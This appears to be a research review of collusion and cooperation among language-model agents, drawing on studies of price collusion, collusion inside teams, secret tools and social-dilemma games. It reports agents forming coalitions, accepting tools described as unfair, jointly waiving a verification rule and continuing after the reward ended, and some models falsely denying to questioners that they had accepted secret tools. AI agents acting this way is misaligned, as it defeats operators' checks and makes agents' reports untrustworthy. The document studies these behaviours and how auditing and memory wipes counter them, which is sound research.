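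Many learning methods meet a weaker and more familiar standard, which guarantees that an agent will do about as well as it could have done with the best single fixed action. This standard does not rule out collusion. Suppose two sellers have no costs, every customer buys from one of them, and the competitive price is 2. Both sellers charge 3 in 99 per cent of rounds and 300 in the remaining 1 per cent. They split the customers equally, so each averages 2.985 a round. A seller that always charged 294 would average about 2.93, and one that always charged 2.56 only about 1.57. No fixed price does better than 2.985, so the sellers meet the standard even though customers always pay at least 3. But in 99 per cent of rounds, a seller would have earned more by charging 2.56 than by charging 3, and domination-avoiding agents act on comparisons of this kind.

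An agent with memory can still be domination-avoiding, even if it keeps separate records for different situations, such as different prices in the last period. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners fall outside the class because of the d in their formula, which lets them give up profit now for more profit later. Nisan and Zerah regard the exclusion of such agents as the main limitation of their result, because sufficiently clever agents will look ahead.

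Ignoring future rounds would also undermine a useful collective. By the general theorem, domination-avoiding agents would stop sharing in the four-agent example, where withholding always gives a higher payoff in the current round. A developer might want such learners as sellers, but not as members of a pool that depends on reciprocity.

### Collusion inside a team

Sellers are rivals by design. In a team with a single stated goal, some members may still pursue another one together. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure this in tasks such as dividing software jobs among agents, scheduling meetings and moving patients through hospitals. The agents talk, and then each makes its choices. Because the team's score F is a known formula, the researchers can calculate what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently. The damage is

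loss = F(reference choices) − F(actual choices)

where the reference is either the best possible set of choices or what the same team does under normal conditions. If a coalition's choices cause a loss of at least Δ, the framework counts it as collusive.

A coalition could also take the best jobs without lowering the total, so Nakamura and colleagues calculate its advantage, which is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Separately, a language model scores the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

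The main experiment opened a private channel between two team members. In one condition the agents received no hint that they should collude, and in another their instructions told the pair to maximise its joint reward. The results cover 19 models, each compared with the same team without a private channel:

| | No hint to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 | 15 |
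| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 | 15 |

Eleven of nineteen is about what would be expected by chance. Averaged over all the models, the private channel clearly raised the message score, by 0.51 points, but the rise in the pair's advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude and then mostly don't act on the plan. The messages themselves may be fairly innocent. In one example from the paper, an agent suggests that the two avoid choosing the same task. GPT-4.1 mini did gain a significant advantage in a longer test, but the researchers chose it for that test because its earlier result had been high.

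When agents did have instructions to collude, their success depended on their position. In the hospital task, one agent controls the supply of shared resources. Coalitions that included it reliably got what they wanted, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little. The researchers recommend watching such agents more closely. Auditing private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

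The loss formula works only if someone can write down the team's goal, and Nakamura and colleagues assume the auditor already knows who belongs to the coalition. The formula would also miss a team that scores well by harming outsiders, because F doesn't include the outsiders' losses.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

The pairs in those teams had no choice about having a private channel. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) let agents choose whether to accept a secret tool. Four agents played either a text version of Cleanup or Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players lay cards face down, say what the cards are, and risk elimination if they lose a challenge. The game offered one agent a secret channel or secret strategic hints, described as unfair to the other players. If the agent accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool became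 active only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But when the offer described the same tools neutrally, they often accepted, and four newer models also accepted more often under neutral wording:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
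|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

A refusal can therefore depend on the word "unfair" rather than on what the tool does, and somebody who wants agents to collude has no reason to use that word.

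In tests with four small open models, acceptance changed both play and scores. In Liar's Bar, agents with a secret channel cut their challenges from 98 per cent of opportunities to 31 per cent, and their average score tripled. About three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, agents outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river, and their scores levelled off while the alliance's kept rising.

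Bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, and the standard offer came from the game's designer, so some models may have treated the tools as legitimate moves. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100 to 52 per cent. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut its acceptance of the hints from 100 to 14 per cent. Most of the other models kept accepting both tools in both tests.

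One agent's refusal can stop an alliance. GPT-4.1 chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for 97 per cent of the hints it accepted, but Claude always declined, so few of those alliances formed. When Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newest models whether they had accepted a secret tool, three sometimes falsely denied it, almost always when the questioner could not check the record.

### Two agents and an impossible rule

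When an operator discovers that two agents have been colluding, the obvious responses are to remove whatever rewarded them or to replace one of them. Cahyono tested both responses and several others in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each check whether a short program does what its specification requires. They exchange evidence in two rounds of messages, each limited to 200 characters, and then accept or reject each other's work. Each verdict must be based on the other agent's complete log. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long and never fit in the messages, so an agent can follow this rule only by rejecting. But an agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work was actually correct, and another 10 when its partner's verdict does. Most of the work is correct, so accepting usually earns more points.

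Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept. This is a mild form of collusion, and Cahyono agrees that relying on a summary is a reasonable response to a rule nobody can follow. The episode still fits the third condition because the agents together waive a check their operator required. It matters more whether they go back to the rule once the reason for breaking it is gone.

Cahyono saved each pair's history when both agents had accepted for the second time, and then restarted copies of it with one thing changed. Any difference between the copies must therefore come from the change or from chance, and not from how the collusion began. The experiment used 15 histories from each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

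| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
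| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Stopping the reward.** Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion. Removing the reward later did little to stop it. Even GPT-6-Luna, the model that responded most to the announcement, colluded in more than half of the episodes, and deleting the instruction to maximise reward made no further difference. A penalty had little effect unless a message explained which rule the agents had broken, and even then it worked well with only one model.

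When the reward was stopped and one agent in each pair was replaced, the new partner never accepted unverified work, so no pair colluded. But the agent that remained still accepted unverified work in 73 per cent of its verdicts when it was GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent when it was DeepSeek and 56 per cent when it was Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

While the reward remained in place, newcomers learned to accept and the collusion returned. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, it formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini pairs, it formed in 13 of 15 runs with an experienced partner and 4 of 15 without one. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, with or without an experienced partner. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

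**Wiping memory.** Agents returned to the rule in every history when Cahyono erased both memories and stopped the reward. Erasing only part of the memory was much less reliable:

| Part erased from both memories, reward stopped | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Private reflections | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26 | 99 | 100 |

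In a small test, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes passed out of their memory. Agents with their full history still colluded in 72 per cent of episodes up to ten episodes after the reward had stopped. Remembering the rewards seems to have sustained the collusion, since remembering only unrewarded collusion wasn't enough.

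**Repairing the rule.** Finally, Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs would fit, and planted faults in Bob's work. Experienced colluders accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 for DeepSeek and 2 of 45 for Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none of it. The repair was in one sense bound to work, because an agent that has read the full log can accept good work without breaking the rule. But the colluders could have kept approving everything, and they read the logs instead.

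In exploratory tests with GPT-6-Luna, the misconduct didn't spread to other behavior. Colluding agents never lied to an auditor to protect their partners, and they accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong in only 2 of 27 cases. They had learned that a summary was good enough, but apparently hadn't learned to disregard rules in general.

It is unclear how far these results extend. Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. When GPT-6-Luna agents searched databases instead of checking programs, announcing the end of the reward nearly stopped the collusion, with both agents accepting in only 1 of 25 episodes.

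### What keeps collusion going

Q-learning sellers, by contrast, stop colluding when they meet a new rival, according to 2022 work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn that Cahyono cites. Each agent's table records which actions were profitable against the competitor it trained with, and a new rival reacts differently. Alice's lesson that a summary is enough doesn't depend on who Bob is, so she carries it to her next partner. If Q-learners trained with the new rival for long enough, they would presumably learn to collude again, as they did with the first.

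| System | What sustains collusion | What stopped it | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers | Future profit, and strategies fitted to one rival | Making agents short-sighted; a new rival | Adding a third or fourth seller |
| Language-model sellers | Instructions, high opening prices and fear of price wars | Nothing tested | Less favourable instructions; fresh agents |
| Language-model checkers | Memory of rewarded acceptance | Wiping both memories with the reward off; repairing the rule | Stopping the reward; replacing one agent while the reward continued |

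An operator therefore needs to find out what sustains the collusion before choosing a remedy. Wiping memory works only if fresh agents behave well, as they did in the checking game. In the pricing market, fresh agents started with very high prices, so a wipe would return them to those prices. The easiest remedy is often to find and fix a rule that agents can't obey while doing their job. That doesn't help against price-fixing, where the incentive to collude is the profit the agents are meant to earn. The remedies for price-fixing are to restrict which learning methods firms may use or to monitor prices. In either setting, monitoring should cover what agents actually do, since they may keep colluding after the incentive is gone and their reports can be false.

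Memory is a particular problem for a collective that pools knowledge. Erasing the shared memory would destroy the findings that make membership worthwhile, and erasing part of it may leave the collusion intact. Cahyono's newcomers also had the advantage of not being able to read the colluders' records. New members of such a collective would lack that protection, and if they had access to a shared log, they might find the habit of colluding already written down, with reasons for following it.

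## Language models in social dilemmas, and four rules meant to help

Language-model sellers kept prices high without any agreement, yet groups of language models have often failed at the kind of cooperation a collective needs. Early models failed largely because they couldn't foresee the consequences of their choices. Newer ones can, but they usually defect when told to maximise their own points. Researchers have therefore begun to test rules under which a selfish agent does best by cooperating.

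### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishery version, they share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone else caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

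The five agents can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock. If four agents take 10 a month and the fifth takes 20, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and only 40 at the start of the third, when the agents want 60. The greedy agent ends up with at most 60 tons, but it would have caught 120 over the year by taking 10 a month. A selfish agent that plans ahead therefore has good reason to hold back for most of the year, provided the others do too.

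Most of the models failed anyway. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, and the open model Qwen-110B in 20 per cent. Many of the others used up the resource in the first month.

Agents seem to overuse the resource more because they misjudge how much is sustainable than because they are greedy. When Piatti and colleagues asked models how much to take with no group involved, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this question also made the resource last longer. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating how much everyone could take before the stock shrank, lengthened survival by four months on average. Among the four best models, agents also overused the resource 22 per cent more when they couldn't talk to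 each other.

The researchers also added a newcomer to established groups of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run, the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### One uncooperative member

Some newer models have no trouble with the lake when every agent cooperates. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, ran GovSim with four agents and found that groups of GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini never overused the resource. They then made one of the four uncooperative, using one of six strategies: greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first, or panic buying. Another model wrote several twelve-month plans for this agent, chose the most effective one, and revised it after each month. The table gives the average number of months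 the resource lasted:

| Model | All four cooperate | One doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 |

Runs ended soonest when an agent was greedy or grabbed the resource first. Punishment did the least damage, because the punishing agent overused the resource only after another agent had broken the limit.

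These results show that the groups are fragile, but they don't show that a member would gain by making its group collapse. In one of the plans, the greedy agent takes 25 tons a month. If the other three keep taking 10 each, the lake runs out in the fourth month and the greedy agent has caught at most 100 tons, when it could have caught 120 by cooperating all year. A patient selfish agent would reject this plan, though a faulty or hostile one might follow it. The other agents couldn't expel the greedy one and could retaliate only by taking more fish themselves. Kulshreshtha and colleagues didn't test any defences.

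### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

A pool of findings depends on contributions rather than the restraint that a lake requires. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied contributions with a public goods game played by seven copies of the same model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and the members split it equally, so with all seven in one group, each token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it.

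Before contributing, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. Because sanctions cost tokens, agents could also free-ride on one another's enforcement.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | How often agents gave 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
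| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first four models answer directly, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 models were trained to reason at length before answering. The reasoning models gave less on average, and one o1-mini agent explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But the evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is mixed. At medium effort, o3-mini never gave 5 or less, and the results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run. The more generous models mostly rewarded one another and rarely punished anyone, whereas people in the experiment that inspired this one punished more often than they rewarded.

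### What six models do without a rule

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four rules that might help. They first measured how models behave without any, in single-round versions of four games:

| Game | Each player's payoff if all cooperate | If all defect |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Traveller's dilemma: two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5; if they differ, both get the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other | 5 | 2 |
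| Trust game: one player decides whether to invest more money with a second, who decides whether to share the returns | 10 | 4 |
| Public goods: three players each keep 1 or put it in a pot, which grows by half before they split it | 1.5 | 1 |

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. They told each one to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times.

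The five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half its games, though in only about a fifth of its public goods games. The average result was 7 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates).

This seems to conflict with the generosity of the non-reasoning models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested, but those agents played repeatedly and had no assigned goal. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the difference may also arise because developers now train even non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models wrote.

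### Repetition and reputation

Under the first rule, repetition, the same agents play multiple rounds, with an 80 per cent chance of another after each, and can see the last three. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 immediately. If its partner then defects for three rounds, the agent loses 1 in each round played, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³, or about 1.95. Because this loss exceeds the gain, retaliation can sustain cooperation.

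The second rule, reputation, gives each agent a new partner every round and a record of that partner's past actions. An agent that cheats avoids retaliation from its victim, but a later partner may retaliate instead.

If Alice's record shows that she defected against Bob, she may have cheated him, or she may have been punishing him for cheating others. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested a simple version of the record, which shows only the partner's own games, and a detailed version, which also shows the histories of the partner's earlier partners. With enough detail, agents can follow a strategy in which everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against somebody who still has it. Agents following this strategy cooperate with those in good standing and defect against the rest.

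### A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Its plan is public and fixed in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. Each agent now has three options, and its payoff is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
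| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other agent delegates too. Mutual delegation is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switched to defecting would get 1 instead of 2. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because an agent facing a defector gets 1 whether it defects or delegates.

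If the mediator cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, the other agent could defect and collect 3, so both delegating would no longer be an equilibrium.

### A contract in the same game

A contract adds payments between the agents that depend on what they do, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose any agent that defects must pay the other 2. A lone defector then keeps 1 of its 3 points, and the agent it cheated gets 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each gets 1 as before:

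| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| The agent defects | 1 | 1 |

Once both agents have signed the contract, each does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 1 has this effect, and in equilibrium neither agent pays anything. Signing carries no risk, because the contract lapses if the other agent refuses. But both agents refusing and then defecting is also an equilibrium, because neither can change anything by signing alone.

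Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four rules can support cooperation among selfish agents. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires the detailed records for the threats behind it to be credible. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under each rule, so one can't predict from the theorem which rule will work best in practice.

### Which rules worked

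The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. The table uses the same scale from 0 to 100. Its last column comes from a simulation in which high-scoring models gradually replace low-scoring ones, while each model keeps playing as before.

| Rule | All four games | Public goods game alone | All four games, after selection |
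|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 33 | 99 |
| Reputation, simple records | 32 | 17 | Not tested |
| Reputation, detailed records | 23 | 10 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70 | 47 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 88 | 100 |

The differences between the rules are clearest in the public goods game, which is also the game most like a shared pool. Retaliation in this game hurts contributors as well as free-riders, whereas a contract penalizes only the free-riders.

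Without a rule, selection reduced cooperation because GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, died out. With a rule, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other. Replacing badly performing agents may therefore strengthen a collective that has good rules but damage one that has none.

The models differed widely in how well they did under each rule:

| Model | Repetition | Reputation, simple records | Mediator | Contract |
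|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 65 | 20 | 85 | 114 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 63 | 28 | 87 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 38 | 86 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 33 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54 | 40 | 58 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 34 | 24 | 45 |

A model can score above 100 under a contract by collecting payments from others. Claude's low score comes mainly from the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. That average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". So a contract can raise the group's total while giving one member a reason to quit.

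GPT-4o did worst with a mediator. It sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but then picked at random to stay unpredictable. Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate. Contracts worked better than mediators with these weaker models, which helps explain the lead contracts had. After selection had removed most of the weaker models, mediators did as well as contracts.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80 and 89 per cent of the mediators that the models proposed made it an equilibrium for both agents to delegate. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts ensured that an agent could never do better by keeping its money. Models that defect without a rule can therefore often write one that removes the incentive to defect.

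### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

The score fell from 59 under repetition to 32 under reputation, where the only change is that partners vary and bring their records with them. People may show the opposite pattern. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to give more when someone other than the recipient would return the favor.

Early defection was part of the problem. In the first round of the public goods and traveller's games, before any agent had a record, most models free-rode or undercut their partner between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, with the Gemini models the only exceptions. Agents then defected against defectors in 80 to 100 per cent of cases, so an early defection could spread from partner to partner.

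An agent gained little from a good reputation under these conditions, because the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no record. Uncertainty about the partner's intentions appeared in 58 per cent of the models' explanations, and returning a favour appeared in none.

Giving agents detailed records lowered cooperation from 32 to 23, although the records should have helped them tell cheats from punishers. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing fewer past rounds tended to raise cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models handle long histories badly, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports more generally that longer recall erodes cooperative intent in language-model agents. Cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

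This is discouraging for a large collective with changing membership, since most members would deal with agents they barely know and rely on records. A group could give members fixed partners, but each agent would then learn from only a few others.

### Who enforces the rules?

In CoopEval, the program that ran the games also played the delegated moves and transferred the points, without error and at no cost. A collective without central authority would need another way to do this. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that comparisons of such rules mostly ignore the rules' cost.

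To enforce a contract, somebody has to know who defected and be able to make them pay. Deposits can secure the payment. Each agent hands over some points before the round, and a program that all the agents have inspected pays them out according to the contract. The validators that helped train Covenant-72B already put down deposits of this kind. Detecting defectors is harder, and as with fines, the payment has to grow as detection gets worse. If the program catches only a quarter of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, each agent must be ready to pay more than 4 points, which is more than anyone can win in a round.

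The agents must also agree on what they signed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a written contract as a way to inform an outside authority of what the agents promised. Language models performed poorly in its bargaining tests when their positions were unequal. This matters for a pool where some agents know far more than others.

A mediator needs less policing because it makes the move itself. In the four-agent example, a program could collect one finding from each agent and release them only once it had all four, so an agent that withheld its finding would get none of the others'. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) supports this approach with an experiment in a simulated market of 18 agents. A mediator that guaranteed each trade for both buyer and seller did better than both costly sanctions and a court that compared complaints with a public record.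 The experimenters concluded that preventing defection works better than punishing it.

But this program couldn't distinguish a valuable finding from a worthless one, and whoever could alter it would control everyone's access to the pool. One solution is to run copies on several members' machines and require the copies to agree, though a coalition controlling enough of them could still take over. Requiring everyone to take part gives each agent a veto, which is manageable with three players but not with thousands. If the contract goes ahead without the holdouts, they can free-ride on those who signed.

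Some forms of cooperation need no enforcer. In one Anthropic experiment, a group of Claude agents negotiated their own truce. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), each agent sees a score for how similar its partner is to itself, and a high score can lead it to cooperate, though someone still has to calculate the scores honestly.

All these rules can help a cartel just as well. Two sellers could sign a contract under which whoever cuts its price compensates the other, or they could let a mediator set both prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn about such collusion. Better enforcement strengthens the first two conditions of stability but may weaken the third, because outsiders have no vote on the contract.

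### The case against prisoner's dilemma tests

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy experiments with current language models can't reliably predict how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The games are very simple, and models have probably read about them in training. The models' choices also depend on wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs. If a model isn't consistently pursuing a goal, its choice to cooperate or defect may not reflect any strategy. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

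The Foundation worries most about false reassurance. An agent that cooperates only because it missed a profitable defection may stop cooperating when it becomes more capable. The Foundation would rather test one property at a time, such as whether an agent keeps a promise that now works against its own objectives, and study separately how that property affects a group. It would then use simulated dilemmas to check the resulting predictions.

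Good evidence suggests that the wording of a game affects how language models play it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma. The larger ones almost always cooperated when the actions were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the researchers changed the payoffs. When the actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", their choices became an erratic mix of the two. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding numerical payoffs to realistic stories made 14 models choose the Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often. When given only the payoffs, the vast majority of models chose it.

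GovSim also illustrates the Foundation's concern. Many of the models that emptied the lake couldn't work out a sustainable catch, though their behavior looked greedy. Some models also withhold information when sharing it wouldn't lower their own payoff, which the payoffs alone don't explain.

The best evidence against memorisation comes from comparing the rules in CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and called the actions A0 and A1, but a Gemini model still recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". Recognition should have had the same effect under every rule, yet the same models went from near-total defection to a score of 80 when a contract changed the payoffs. A memorised answer can't easily explain this, especially as the agents had to design the contracts themselves. The agents' explanations mostly cited their own payoffs and what the other players would rationally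 do.

The reply is convincing for mediators and contracts, where behaviour followed the incentives, but it fails for reputation, where agents cooperated less with proven cooperators than with strangers. The reply also concerns only how well models pursue a goal they are given. CoopEval doesn't show what models would do without the instruction to maximise points, or whether they would keep pursuing that goal over months of work.

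Part of the objection is weaker for more goal-directed models. GPT-4o chose at random even when it could identify the best move, while the newer models usually followed the payoffs, so their defections are better evidence of strategy. But CoopEval's models all date from 2024 and 2025, and more recent ones still don't always follow their incentives. Cahyono's GPT-6-Luna agents, for example, often kept approving unchecked work after the reward for it had ended. Stronger pursuit of goals also doesn't address the concern that models recognise tests.

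As agents get better at finding exceptions that benefit them, a collective can rely less on their habits of generosity and more on rules that make cooperation serve each agent's interests, as long as those rules have no loopholes. CoopEval's games offer few loopholes because every contribution is worth the same. In a real pool, an agent could satisfy the contract by submitting a worthless finding, and a more goal-directed agent would be more likely to try this.

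## Agents that can share information at no cost

In CoopEval's games, an agent earned more by defecting unless a rule changed its payoffs. But much of the sharing in a collective, such as forwarding a file or answering a question, has no such drawback and takes an agent almost no effort. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models share under these conditions. Sending information left the sender's revenue unchanged, and every agent had instructions to maximise the revenue of the whole group. When contributing makes an agent worse off, as with pooled data, free-riding explains why agents hold back. These agents gained nothing by withholding information, so any failure to share needs a different explanation.

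### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with a different ten. Each agent always has two tasks. Completing a task requires four pieces chosen at random and earns the agent $10,000. An agent's own ten pieces would be enough for only about one task in 19,000, so no agent can gain by leaving the group.

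The agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces, post to a public channel and submit finished tasks, any number of times. A public directory lists who holds what, and a board shows how much revenue each agent has earned. Agents can also send a false value, which halves the revenue from any task that uses it, and only the recipient bears that loss.

The best policy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task once it is complete. Agents can answer one round's requests in time for the next, so the group can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a game. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks per game, because agents gradually accumulate pieces they will need later.

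In one example from the paper, agent 7 urgently needs a customer analysis that only agent 4 holds. Agent 4 could send it at once and lose nothing, but it asks what agent 7 can offer in return. Agent 7 offers a budget that agent 4 needs, and they trade. Each agent moves once per round, so the bargaining delays the analysis by about a round.

Agent 4's other task is stuck because it needs one piece of market data. It has asked agent 5 three times and agent 10 twice, but neither has sent it, even though agent 10 is advertising it on the public channel. This is a failure to cooperate, since an agent could help and doesn't. Agent 4 has also never asked agent 2, which the directory lists as another holder. That is a failure to coordinate, in which agents want the right result but don't organize their actions to get it.

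### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran five games with each model:

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of perfect play | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 79% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 46% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 39% | 45% | 95% |
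| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 30% | 66% | 68% |
| o3 | 34 | 17% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 6% | 77% | 11% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers exceed 100 per cent because its agents also sent pieces that nobody had requested. All of these groups met the second condition of stability, since no agent gained by withholding, but most earned far less than they could have because their agents still did not share enough.

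OpenAI's o3 did much worse than o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model. Across all eight models, performance had almost no correlation with a popular measure of general capability (r = 0.16). But eight models are too few to show whether the two are related, since the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

Extending games to 30 rounds raised o3's performance somewhat, to about a quarter of perfect play. Doubling the group to 20 agents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of perfect play from 79 to 73 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 46 to 20 per cent.

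### Unwilling or unable?

To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers automated one side of the communication at a time. In one version, a program requested every missing piece from every listed holder in every round, and the agents decided whether to reply. A low score here should indicate unwillingness to share. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents decided what to request and when to submit. A low score there should indicate inability to coordinate. The table gives the share of perfect play:

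| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
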